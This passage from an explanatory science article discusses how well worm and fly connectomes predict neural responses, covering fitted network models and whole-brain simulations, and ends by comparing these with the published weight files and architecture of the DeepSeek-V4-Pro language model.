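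Peptides can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. The gene data suggest that the neuron AFD inhibits AIY through glutamate, but AFD excites AIY because of a peptide. A model that included the correct wiring and glutamate receptor but not the peptide would predict the wrong sign for this connection.

### Communities and hubs

Even if individual connections don't match individual responses, the wiring and the network of responses might be organised in the same way. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024; later published in PRX Life) tested this for the 188 neurons of the head. The researchers reduced both networks to lists of which neurons connect to which, and combined chemical synapses and gap junctions in the wiring.

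| | Wiring | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Share of possible connections | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |

The clustering coefficient measures how often two partners of a neuron are also partners of each other. The response network has fewer connections than the 1,310 in the atlas, probably because the atlas figure includes neurons' responses to their own stimulation. The team found the communities with a stochastic block model, a statistical method that groups neurons with similar patterns of connections. The wiring still had more communities than the response network when the team adjusted the thresholds to make both networks equally dense.

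They compared the two sets of communities with the adjusted Rand score, which is based on how many pairs of neurons both groupings put together or both keep apart. The score is corrected for chance, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The communities from the wiring and from the responses scored 0.105.

This score is low, but it could not have reached 1. Even if every small community fit entirely inside a large one, the score would be only about 0.45, because one network has 20 communities and the other has six. In the membership lists, 391 of the 1,059 pairs of neurons that share a community in the wiring also share one in the responses, about twice the 190 expected by chance. The two networks agree somewhat, but the wiring would be a poor guide to which neurons share a community in the responses. When Dvali and colleagues forced both networks to have the same number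 of communities, the score fell to 0.014 with 20 each and 0.002 with six.

The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, was the main exception. One community in the wiring contains all 20 of its neurons, and 15 of them appear together in a response community of 17. The pharynx has only two synaptic connections with the rest of the nervous system, so it is easy to detect as a separate group. But its response community interacts much more with the others than expected from the wiring. The peptide maps showed many possible signals into the pharynx, although the community analysis can't show whether peptides explain the interaction.

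The team also looked in each network for a "rich club", a group of highly connected neurons that connect to one another more than expected. The two rich clubs shared only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair involved in backward movement. A researcher who used the connectome to choose the most influential neurons would therefore have missed most of the hubs in the response network.

Some of the divergence may come from treating all connections alike. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) stimulated neurons one by one in a simulation based on the worm's wiring and grouped the neurons whose voltages rose and fell together. Gap junctions strongly influenced these groups, which did not simply match the communities in the combined wiring. But this is a prediction from a model in which conductance depends only on the number of junctions, so it doesn't show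 how much gap junctions shape the responses of real worms.

### How wiring can predict responses that do not resemble it

A response map can look very different from a wiring diagram even if every signal travels through the wiring. Suppose that neuron A excites B with a strength of 0.8 and D with a strength of 0.4. B excites C with a strength of 0.8 and inhibits D with a strength of 0.5. If an experimenter holds A's activity at 1, the others settle at these values:

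| From A to | Direct connection? | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | No | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| D | Yes | 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 | 0 |

C responds without a direct connection to A, while D has a direct connection but doesn't respond. For a larger linear network, the same calculation is

$$r = u + Wu + W^2u + W^3u + \dots$$

where $u$ is the stimulus, $W$ contains the signed strengths and $r$ is the final response. (The sum settles to a fixed value only if the effects shrink over successive steps.) The term $Wu$ covers the direct connections, $W^2u$ the two-step routes, and so on. The wiring diagram shows which entries of $W$ can differ from zero, but the response map depends on the whole sum.

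The wiring still limits which response maps are possible. If a modeller mistakenly replaced the connection from B to C with one from D to C, C could receive a signal only through D. Since D doesn't respond to A, no choice of connection strengths could make C respond to A.

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used this kind of constraint to model the atlas data. Their model is a linear network with random noise, whose connection strengths can be nonzero only where the connectome has synapses. They fitted the strengths to recordings from some of the worms, then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fitting.

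The model predicted these responses 92 per cent as well as the responses of one group of worms predicted those of another. If the two groups' responses had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the model's correlation would be 0.46. This measure makes sense because no model with one set of strengths can predict differences between worms that come from their individual histories or states. But a model can score a high percentage and still be only fairly modest at predicting what a particular worm will do.

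The model also predicted the activity of neurons left out of the data, using the activity of the others. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar had found in simulations that this should be possible with a connectome and recordings from some of the neurons. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had reported that, in the real worm, a model with the connectome predicted the activity of withheld neurons better than models without it.

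Creamer and colleagues also fitted models with shuffled wiring, which had the same number of connections but between the wrong neurons, and these did much worse. A connectome could help simply by reducing the number of connection strengths to estimate. The 188 head neurons have about 35,000 possible connections, of which the wiring used by Dvali and colleagues contains 3,250. Shuffled wiring reduces that number equally, so the real wiring's advantage must come from which neurons it connects. The Transmitter reports that a model with no wiring constraint also performed poorly.

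This advantage doesn't extend to every task. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used the worm's connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage to solve artificial problems. Randomised wirings often did better than the real ones. The real wiring contains information about the worm's activity, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better network for other purposes.

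Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the model's predictions. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". That may well be true on average, but the fit can't rule out a larger role for peptides. If a peptide carries a signal from A to C, and synapses also lead from A through B to C, fitting can strengthen the model's synapses until they account for the response. As with an unmapped gap junction, the model would then mispredict the effect of silencing B. Creamer cautioned that for an individual connection, signalling outside synapses "may be very important", and that differences between worms could hide some of this signalling.

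This model's success also conflicts less with the failed fit of 2023 than it seems to, because the two analyses used different models and different scores. The later one allowed for the responses' limited reproducibility, while $R^2$ counts all unpredictable variation as error. Both teams had to fit the strengths, because the connectome alone didn't give accurate responses. The later result is still a preprint, and *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) cites it in a version from May 2026.

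*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the two kinds of data in the fly as well. Researchers would stimulate neurons to estimate how strongly they affect one another, using the connectome as a starting assumption about which effects are likely. This could greatly reduce the number of experiments, which matters because testing every pair of neurons in the fly's brain isn't feasible.

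### Limits of the recordings

Calcium follows voltage slowly and imperfectly. Many worm neurons send graded signals, and a small change in voltage may affect a partner without changing its calcium enough to see. Some wired pairs that looked unconnected could therefore have been transmitting. The recordings captured one image every half second, so they also can't show the order of events a few tens of milliseconds apart.

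The slow signal and the many routes both make it hard to infer direct connections from responses. Randi and colleagues say that doing so might require cleaner data. Kinger and colleagues attempt it using recordings of worms under varying stimuli. They separate the influence of a neuron's activity a quarter of a second ago from that of its earlier activity. They report better agreement with the connectome than existing methods, which suggests that part of the apparent mismatch comes from how researchers analyse activity. But neurons missing from the recordings can still distort the result.

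Stimulating one neuron at a time also misses effects that require several neurons to be active together. If neuron C responds only when neurons A and B are both active, stimulating A or B alone won't reveal either connection. The engineered worms were also unusually slow. After the drug treatment that switched on their light-sensitive proteins, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second even when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

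The atlas describes worms held still, but neurons can change their role when a worm moves. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded from freely moving worms and found neurons whose relation to behaviour changed with the animal's state. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 paper on context-dependent connectivity in the worm, notes that worms can learn within a minute, so a map averaged over trials can miss changes that matter for behaviour.

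The same limit applies to the fitted model. Apart from noise, a linear network with fixed strengths responds to a given stimulus the same way whatever else the worm is doing. It may predict held-out worms well partly because they were immobilised and mostly quiet, like the worms used to fit it. Testing it on moving or hungry worms would show whether one set of strengths is enough. Leifer's team also plans to track peptides after each stimulus with optical sensors, which could separate the two routes that the fitted strengths may have combined.

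## Simulations built from connectomes and the information they had to add

To simulate a connectome, a modeller has to give a value to every symbol in the neuron equation, including those the map doesn't provide. The missing values can come from other experiments, assumptions or fitting. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole fly brain with one adjustable number. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion and trained the 734 unknown values. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled 15 of the worm neurons that control crawling and estimated the signs and strengths of their synapses from recordings.

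| | Whole fly brain | Fly motion pathway | Worm crawling neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons simulated | 127,400 | 45,669 | 15, driven by recordings of 112 others |
| From the map | Synapse counts | Synapse counts, averaged by cell type | Which neurons connect; gap-junction weights |
| From other data | Signs; electrical properties | Signs | Each neuron's basic response curve |
| Main assumption | All neurons are identical and silent at rest | All cells of a type are identical | The 15 neurons don't affect the other 112 |
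| Fitted | One constant | 734 values | Signs and strengths of synaptic connections, biases, two constants |
| Fitted to | One motor neuron's response to sugar | Success at detecting motion | 22 recordings of neural activity |
| Checked against | 164 experimental results | 26 published studies | Recorded activity and earlier experiments |

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

In the model by Shiu and colleagues, every neuron has the same resting voltage $E$ of −52 millivolts, the same threshold of −45 and the same time constant $\tau$ of 20 milliseconds. The team took these values from earlier models and recordings. Between spikes, the voltage follows

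$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - E) + s_i, \qquad \tau_s\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the input from synapses, which fades with a time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 milliseconds. Each time neuron $j$ fires, $s_i$ jumps by $c\,\sigma_j N_{ij}$ after a short delay. A neuron that reaches the threshold fires and returns to rest.

The sign $\sigma_j$ comes from the transmitter predictions of Eckstein and colleagues. It is −1 if more than half of neuron $j$'s synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, and +1 otherwise. This rule treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as excitatory, and Shiu and colleagues expect the model to represent them less well.

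Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the constant $c$. They chose 0.275 millivolts because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because $s_i$ fades faster than the voltage can follow, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak, so about 160 synapses would have to be active at once to bring a resting neuron to threshold. Recordings from the fly's smell system suggested roughly 0.2 millivolts per synapse, about five times the model's value. The smell and feeding circuits may really differ, but a constant chosen to produce the right output can also compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the absolute firing rates to be accurate and rely on comparisons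 between conditions.

They set $c$ to make sugar activate MN9, so that activation does not test the model. Its predictions about which neurons lie between the two are a better test. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9.

The team then ran a larger test in living flies. They used light to activate 106 cell types in the feeding region, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

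| | Proboscis lifted | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent. The model found ten of the 14 effective types with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall score. Of all 164 predictions the team could compare with experiments, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

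Some predictions contradicted biologists' expectations. One group of taste neurons, labelled by the receptor Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to it. In the model, activating them inhibited MN9. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies and found that fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that a strong sugar stimulus would overcome this inhibition but not inhibition from bitter-sensing neurons, and the flies behaved as predicted.

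A test on grooming showed that the simulation could predict a neuron's response better than the synapse counts of individual connections could. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron in the grooming circuit. From those counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate aBN1. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1, and silencing them allows JO-F to activate it. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

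The signs of the connections mattered more than their exact strengths. Accuracy stayed at 85 per cent or more when the team raised or lowered $c$ by 30 per cent, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, and when they made inhibition 50 per cent stronger or weaker. But when they made glutamate excitatory, the model no longer predicted that bitter taste or the Ir94e neurons would inhibit feeding. Among cell types that had no effect, the share that the screen wrongly flagged rose from 1 to 16 per cent. The correct predictions therefore depended on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory, which the map could not supply.

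Two of the model's failures suggest what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom probably inhibits Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. Silencing Scapula could free Roundup from inhibition in a fly, but every neuron in the model rests at zero spikes per second, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it works through a peptide the model lacks.

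### What a fly's visual system learns from a task

Lappalainen and colleagues could not use the same shortcut, because detecting motion means comparing what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago, and the result depends on each cell's timing. Suppose a cell receives excitation from one point in the visual field and inhibition from a neighbouring point, and an edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them. With the same synapse counts, the cell's response can differ depending on how long the inhibition lasts. If it lasts only 10 milliseconds, it never overlaps with the excitation, and the cell responds equally to both directions. If it lasts 100 milliseconds, it cancels the excitation whenever the edge reaches the inhibitory point first, and the cell responds to only one direction.

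A modeller who knows that the circuit detects motion can rule out the shorter value. Lappalainen and colleagues did this for all the unknown values at once by showing the model film clips and adjusting the values to reduce its errors in reporting how the image moved. In outline, they looked for

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\tau,\,E,\,\phi}\;\sum_t \big\| D_\phi\big(V(t)\big) - q(t)\big\|$$

where $q(t)$ is the true motion at each point of the image and $V(t)$ contains the voltages of the simulated neurons. $D_\phi$ is a small artificial network, trained at the same time, that converts voltages into an estimate of motion. The synapse counts and signs stay fixed. $D_\phi$ receives only the voltages at the present moment, so it can't detect motion by itself. The simulated neurons have to make the comparison over time.

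The team trained 50 models with the same wiring and kept the ten that did best at the task. They compared these models' responses to flashes and moving edges with results from 26 studies of living flies. They had not used any recordings of neural activity in the training. The models' median response matched the known preference for brightening or darkening in all 32 cell types for which biologists have established one, and the single best model matched it in 30. The models also reproduced the direction preferences of the T4 and T5 cells, the first neurons in the fly's visual pathway that respond to motion in a particular direction.

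The team removed information from the model to test what each prediction depended on. A version with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted which cells prefer brightening and which prefer darkening. This is probably because every inhibitory connection reverses the preference, so the signs of the connections along the route from the eye largely determine it. The random version predicted direction selectivity poorly, so that prediction needed training on the task. It also needed detailed wiring, since models given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, did badly even after training. Information about which individual cells connect was enough to predict whether a cell prefers some direction of motion, but not which direction.

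The task did not always lead to a single answer. The models fell into three groups in their predictions for T4c cells, which respond to upward motion in living flies:

| Predicted preference of T4c | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The models that got T4c's preferred direction backwards did less than half a per cent worse at the task, so the wiring and the task alone give weak grounds for choosing between the groups. These models also swapped the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two inhibitory cell types that feed T4c from either side. A single measurement, the preferred direction of T4c in a living fly, is enough to identify the correct group and therefore the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

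Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that training on a task often fails to recover the activity of individual neurons. Sparse wiring may explain why it worked better in the fly model. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated each as a brain with a known connectome, and trained a second network with the same connections but unknown strengths. The median correlation between the responses of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10 per cent of possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent were. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two cases, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not across pairs.

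This approach requires researchers to know already what the circuit is for. For most of the brain, nobody could write down the task so precisely. The visual system does more than detect motion, and values trained only for motion may be wrong for its other tasks.

### Worm neurons driven by recordings

Morrison and Young obtained the missing values from neural activity instead of a task. They chose 15 neurons associated with the worm's forward and backward crawling, and described each neuron's calcium level $x_i$ with

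$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f(x_i) + d_i + \beta\sum_j G_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\max(x_j, 0)$$

The function $f$, based on voltage recordings from worm neurons, gives each neuron a low and a high stable state, and the bias $d_i$ makes one of them more stable than the other. The gap-junction weights $G_{ij}$ come from the connectome, which also shows which synaptic weights $A_{ij}$ must be zero. The model doesn't use synapse counts for the remaining connections, because many of these connections combine excitatory and inhibitory receptors, so the count doesn't give the net effect.

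To find the other weights, Morrison and Young used 22 recordings that Atanas and colleagues had made of freely moving worms. Once the neurons' activity is known and $\beta$ is chosen, the equation is linear in the weights and biases, so linear regression can estimate them. A positive weight means the connection excites overall, and a negative weight means it inhibits. They averaged the estimates across recordings and then set $\tau$ so that the simulated neurons switched states at a realistic speed.

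In the simulation, the activity of forward neurons rose and fell together, as did that of backward neurons, and the two groups alternated irregularly as they do in living worms. Spells in either direction lasted 12 to 20 seconds on average in both the simulation and the recordings. When the synapses were removed, the forward neurons stayed in step but no longer switched clearly, whereas removing the gap junctions left them switching sharply but out of step. This suggests that gap junctions keep the neurons in step and synapses make them switch, though so far this has been shown only in the model.

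But the simulation received the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input. Activity in much of the worm's brain reflects the direction the worm is crawling, so that input may already have contained the timing of the switches. Regression can also give the wrong sign to a connection between two neurons that merely tend to be active together.

Removing neurons from the model gives a more independent check. Without the RIB neurons, the model spent 23 per cent of the time in the forward state instead of 46, and more time paused. This is broadly consistent with experiments in which killing these neurons slowed real worms down. Without the AIB neurons, the model's forward runs became longer, as in experiments, but its reversals did not become less frequent, although one of those experiments found that they did in real worms.

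The model matched the stimulation atlas of Randi and colleagues less well. Activating a forward neuron in the model always inhibited the backward neurons, whereas in real worms it excited some and inhibited others. Morrison and Young think the difference could come from routes through neurons outside the group of 15, which they left out to keep the model small enough to analyse.

### When similar wiring goes with different responses

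The models of the fly's visual system assume that a neuron's response is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) tested assumptions of this kind by recording the visual responses of 43 cell types and comparing them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were good for orientation tuning but surprisingly poor for the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which the cell responds.

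Currier and a colleague reported in a conference abstract on the same project, *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (2025), that adding up a cell's inputs, weighted by synapse count, described its responses poorly. Strong inputs had more influence than their share of synapses suggested, partly because the strong inputs to a cell tended to respond alike. According to Yongqi Li's 2025 summary of the journal paper, a strong input is one that supplies at least 5 per cent of a cell's input synapses, and only about a tenth of connections are that strong.

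They also found that cell types with similar responses tended to have similar wiring, but cell types with similar wiring did not reliably have similar responses. Both can be true if similar wiring is much more common than similar responses. Suppose that 100 pairs of cell types have similar wiring, 20 pairs have similar responses and 16 pairs have both. Then 80 per cent of the pairs with similar responses also have similar wiring, but only 16 per cent of the pairs with similar wiring have similar responses. In this example, a researcher who assumed that two cell types with similar wiring respond similarly would usually be wrong.

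This conflicts less directly with the success of Lappalainen and colleagues than it might seem to. Currier and Clandinin tested predictions drawn fairly directly from anatomy, such as receptive field size estimated from the spread of a cell's branches. In the model of Lappalainen and colleagues, training could adjust the strength of each type of connection and the timing of each cell, so two cell types with similar wiring could end up with different responses. Both results imply that cells' responses depend heavily on these extra values.

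Clandinin told The Transmitter that connectome-based simulations give a sketch of what a brain area does but are less useful for fine detail. He compared them to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close.

Orientation tuning is an exception, because the prediction came before the measurement. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that several cell types in the fly's visual system, including Dm3 cells, respond to edges at particular angles. According to Li's summary, the measured responses of the Dm3 cells matched the prediction. A person can apparently predict some properties correctly by studying the wiring diagram, without running a simulation.

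Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match recorded behaviour or neural responses. He had built his own model of the fly's visual system before the full connectome was available. His team silenced sets of neurons in courting male flies, measured how their behaviour changed, and trained a network to show the same change when the team silenced its matching part. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions.

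Some of this difficulty is expected, because a model built from an incomplete map will have some wrong connections. Cowley also argues that copying one fly's connections exactly could obscure principles that hold for all flies. But a worse fit can be useful, because if a model with accurate wiring can't match the recordings, something else is missing. A more flexible model might have hidden the problem by fitting the recordings with connections that don't exist in the fly.

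### Virtual flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and their collaborators released a map of a male fly's central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). It contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Earlier maps covered the brain or the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This one joins the two, so a researcher can follow a pathway from the eyes to the circuits that drive movement (Virtual Fly Brain, *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system*, 2026).

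Within days, programmers were posting videos of simulated fly brains playing Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. According to the software engineer Alex Wormuth, quoted in Gizmodo, each frame of his Doom version stimulates sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal.

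Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator had said that it was overtrained on one piece of music and failed on others because it made little use of what was on the screen. A system like this can succeed by learning a fixed sequence of movements, whatever the fly neurons are doing.

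Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and for these Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point". The controls might be a weighted sum of the neurons' activity,

$$y_k(t) = \sum_i R_{ki}\,r_i(t)$$

where $y_k$ is the signal for control $k$, $r_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and training sets the weights $R_{ki}$. With 166,000 neurons and ten controls, there would be 1.66 million weights to train. The neurons only have to respond to different screens in different ways, and the trained weights can do the rest. A random network can also provide varied responses, as in Nichele's tests of worm connectomes, which used a similar design.

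Mineault makes the same criticism of projects that train the connectome itself by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. The map limits which connections can exist, but the training supplies their strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained a network this way, and their work differs mainly in how they checked it. They compared individual simulated neurons with the same neurons in living flies, and showed that the predictions got worse when they removed parts of the wiring. A high score in Doom can't be checked against living flies in this way.

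Mineault still welcomes the public's interest and thinks some of the experiments could lead to real science. He says that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from sensation to movement is a research-grade problem.

### Separating good wiring from good fitting

Researchers can test whether a simulation depends on its wiring by scrambling the wiring and running it again. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths in their simulated fly brain 100 times. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of the 100 shuffled networks. This rules out the possibility that almost any network with the same mixture of strengths would produce this response.

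The comparison with shuffled networks is much weaker evidence that the details are right. A complete shuffle destroys nearly all the brain's structure, so taste neurons no longer connect mainly to the feeding region. A map with a fifth of its connections wrong might still pass this test easily. The comparison was also unfair if the shuffled networks kept the value of $c$ chosen for the real wiring. The reduced models of Lappalainen and colleagues are a harder test. They kept the connections between cell types but lost the detail about individual cells, and the team trained each version afresh. Training still could not compensate for the missing detail.

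Testing a model on new stimuli can reveal whether it works only for the data used to fit it. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models on film clips and tested them on flashes and moving edges, so the models had to generalise. But the researchers relied on decades of work on the motion pathway to choose the task and the cells to examine. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most published models have made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

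Predicting the effect of a new intervention is a harder test to pass by luck or prior knowledge, and it can expose a pathway that fitting has strengthened to make up for a missing one. Shiu and colleagues tested their model this way on the fly's response to water. They silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary, and five of them did reduce the response. They also silenced five neurons that it predicted were unnecessary. Four had no effect, but the fifth, Usnea, which is probably a peptide neuron, did. The sample was only eleven neurons, all from a circuit that the same group had studied for years, but the model had not been fitted to any water data.

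Researchers have confirmed predictions from the map without a simulation. *Connectomes: a re-emerging hub dataset for neuroscience* (2026) describes a group of eight neurons in the nerve cord, called AN08B098, that connect to the fly's giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape. From this wiring, researchers predicted that they would influence escape. Activating the eight neurons with light made the giant fibre more excitable, and staining showed that they release acetylcholine, which fits with excitation. The map suggested which neurons to test, but the researchers needed these experiments to find the transmitter and the effect.

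These results give some support to the optimistic view in *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in *Nature Methods*, that fly connectomes already make it possible to predict function from structure. The most reliable predictions so far are fairly coarse, such as whether a neuron takes part in a behaviour and whether it promotes or suppresses that behaviour.

### Measuring the missing values in a whole worm

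Instead of guessing these values or fitting them from one task, Haspel and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose collecting enough data to determine them throughout the nervous system of *C. elegans*. They define reverse engineering as finding out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, well enough to simulate the worm's response to any stimulus in any context.

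Researchers would use light to activate neurons and record from them in hundreds of thousands of experiments. Because worms have nearly the same neurons and connections as one another, the researchers could combine data from many animals and use machine learning to fit one model to all of it.

Randi and colleagues made 80 stimulations per recording for their atlas. At that rate, 100,000 stimulations would take 1,250 recordings, about eleven times as many worms as they used. The number of recordings would grow quickly if researchers also activated neurons in pairs and repeated the experiments in hungry, moving or recently trained worms.

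A model fitted to combined data from many worms may also fail to describe any one of them, as happened with averages in the crab experiments. Researchers could check by fitting the model to some worms, silencing neurons in others, and testing whether it predicts what each of those worms does next.

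## What a file of network weights fixes and what it needs from outside

Neuroscientists might need hundreds of thousands of experiments to find the values missing from the worm's connectome, but the corresponding values for an artificial network are already in a file. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, which takes a text and scores every possible next piece of text. The published files can show what the weights determine and what has to come from elsewhere.

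### The files in the release

*Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a copy of the release on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, has about 1.6 trillion weights in 64 files. Most of the files are 13.9 gigabytes, which suggests a total of nearly 900 gigabytes.

The other files are tiny by comparison. A configuration file gives the network's dimensions, such as its 61 layers. A tokenizer file contains the rules for splitting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or special markers. An encoding script turns a conversation into a single string. Four more scripts convert the weights into a suitable format, define the network's operations, carry out the low-level arithmetic and choose each new token. The five scripts total 2,430 lines and rely on general-purpose software that the user has to install separately.

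The release doesn't include the training data. That data would help explain why the weights have their values, but the model can run without it.

### One token's path through the network

Suppose a user types "hello" and the word is a single token. The encoding script puts a marker before it to show that the user's turn has begun, and more markers after it to show where the reply should start. The tokenizer turns the string into a list of whole numbers, one for each token. Each number is the index of a row in a table of weights. The row for "hello" contains 7,168 numbers, which represent the word inside the network.

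As the token passes through the layers, the network keeps four lists of 7,168 numbers for it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model, each operation updates the lists by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ contains the four lists and $F_l$ is the operation. The matrix $A_l$ combines the four lists into one for $F_l$ to work on, $C_l$ distributes the result among the four, and $B_l$ mixes the old lists with one another. These three matrices aren't in the weights files. The code computes them from $X_l$ with the help of other weights, so they differ from token to token. For $B_l$, it makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows 20 times so that each adds up to almost exactly 1. The number 20 comes from the configuration file.

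One of the operations is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. To reduce computation, the model pools those tokens into groups, averaging their numbers in learned proportions. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes two versions. Some layers pool the text by a factor of four, which gives 262,144 groups for the longest text the model accepts (about a million tokens), and then use only the 1,024 most relevant groups. Others pool it by a factor of 128, which gives 8,192 groups for the same text, and use them all. The configuration file lists which version each layer uses.

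The other main operation sends the token through a few "experts", which are small networks inside a layer. Each layer has 384 experts to choose from, plus one that every token uses. In most layers, the code scores the 384 with a formula and picks six. In the first three layers, a fixed rule picks them based on the token's number. As a result, each token uses only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion weights, or about 3 per cent.

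After the last layer, a matrix of weights turns the token's numbers into 129,280 scores, one for each token that could come next. A script picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

| Step | Operation comes from | Numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the conversation | Encoding script | The user's text |
| Split it into tokens | Tokenizer | Tokenizer |
| Look up each token | Model script | Weights |
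| Update the four lists | Model and arithmetic scripts | Weights, configuration |
| Apply attention and experts | Model and arithmetic scripts | Weights, configuration |
| Score the next tokens | Model script | Weights |
| Choose one | Generation script | Temperature and random seed |

### Exact answers from three neurons

The same kind of calculation is easy to follow in the circuit of neurons A, B and C, whose output depended on values that the synapse counts didn't include. As an artificial network, it has a weight of 1.0 from A to C, 0.5 from A to B and −1.0 from B to C. The code replaces negative sums with zero. If A is active at 1, then

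$$B = \max(0,\; 0.5 \times 1) = 0.5, \qquad C = \max(0,\; 1.0 \times 1 - 1.0 \times 0.5) = 0.5$$

No other output is possible. Someone with the weights and the rule can also calculate the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect C.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | C if the weight rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A to B | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| B to C | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

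The gradient for the weight from A to B is negative because raising that weight makes B more active, and B inhibits C. The gradient is the product of the effects along the route. A small increase in the weight raises B by the same amount, and the weight of −1.0 from B to C turns this into an equal drop in C.

Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in a single backward pass from the output. The equivalent experiment in a worm would be to change the strength of one synapse slightly, record the result, and repeat this for thousands of synapses.

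A gradient is reliable only for small changes. If the weight from A to B rose by 1, the gradient would predict an output of −0.5, but the real output would be 0 because the code replaces negative values with 0. For large changes, a researcher can run the network again. Removing B, for example, gives an output of exactly 1.0. This result is calculated from the network's own weights and code, so a missing connection can't make it wrong, as it can with a fitted connectome model's prediction.

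### The same weights with different code

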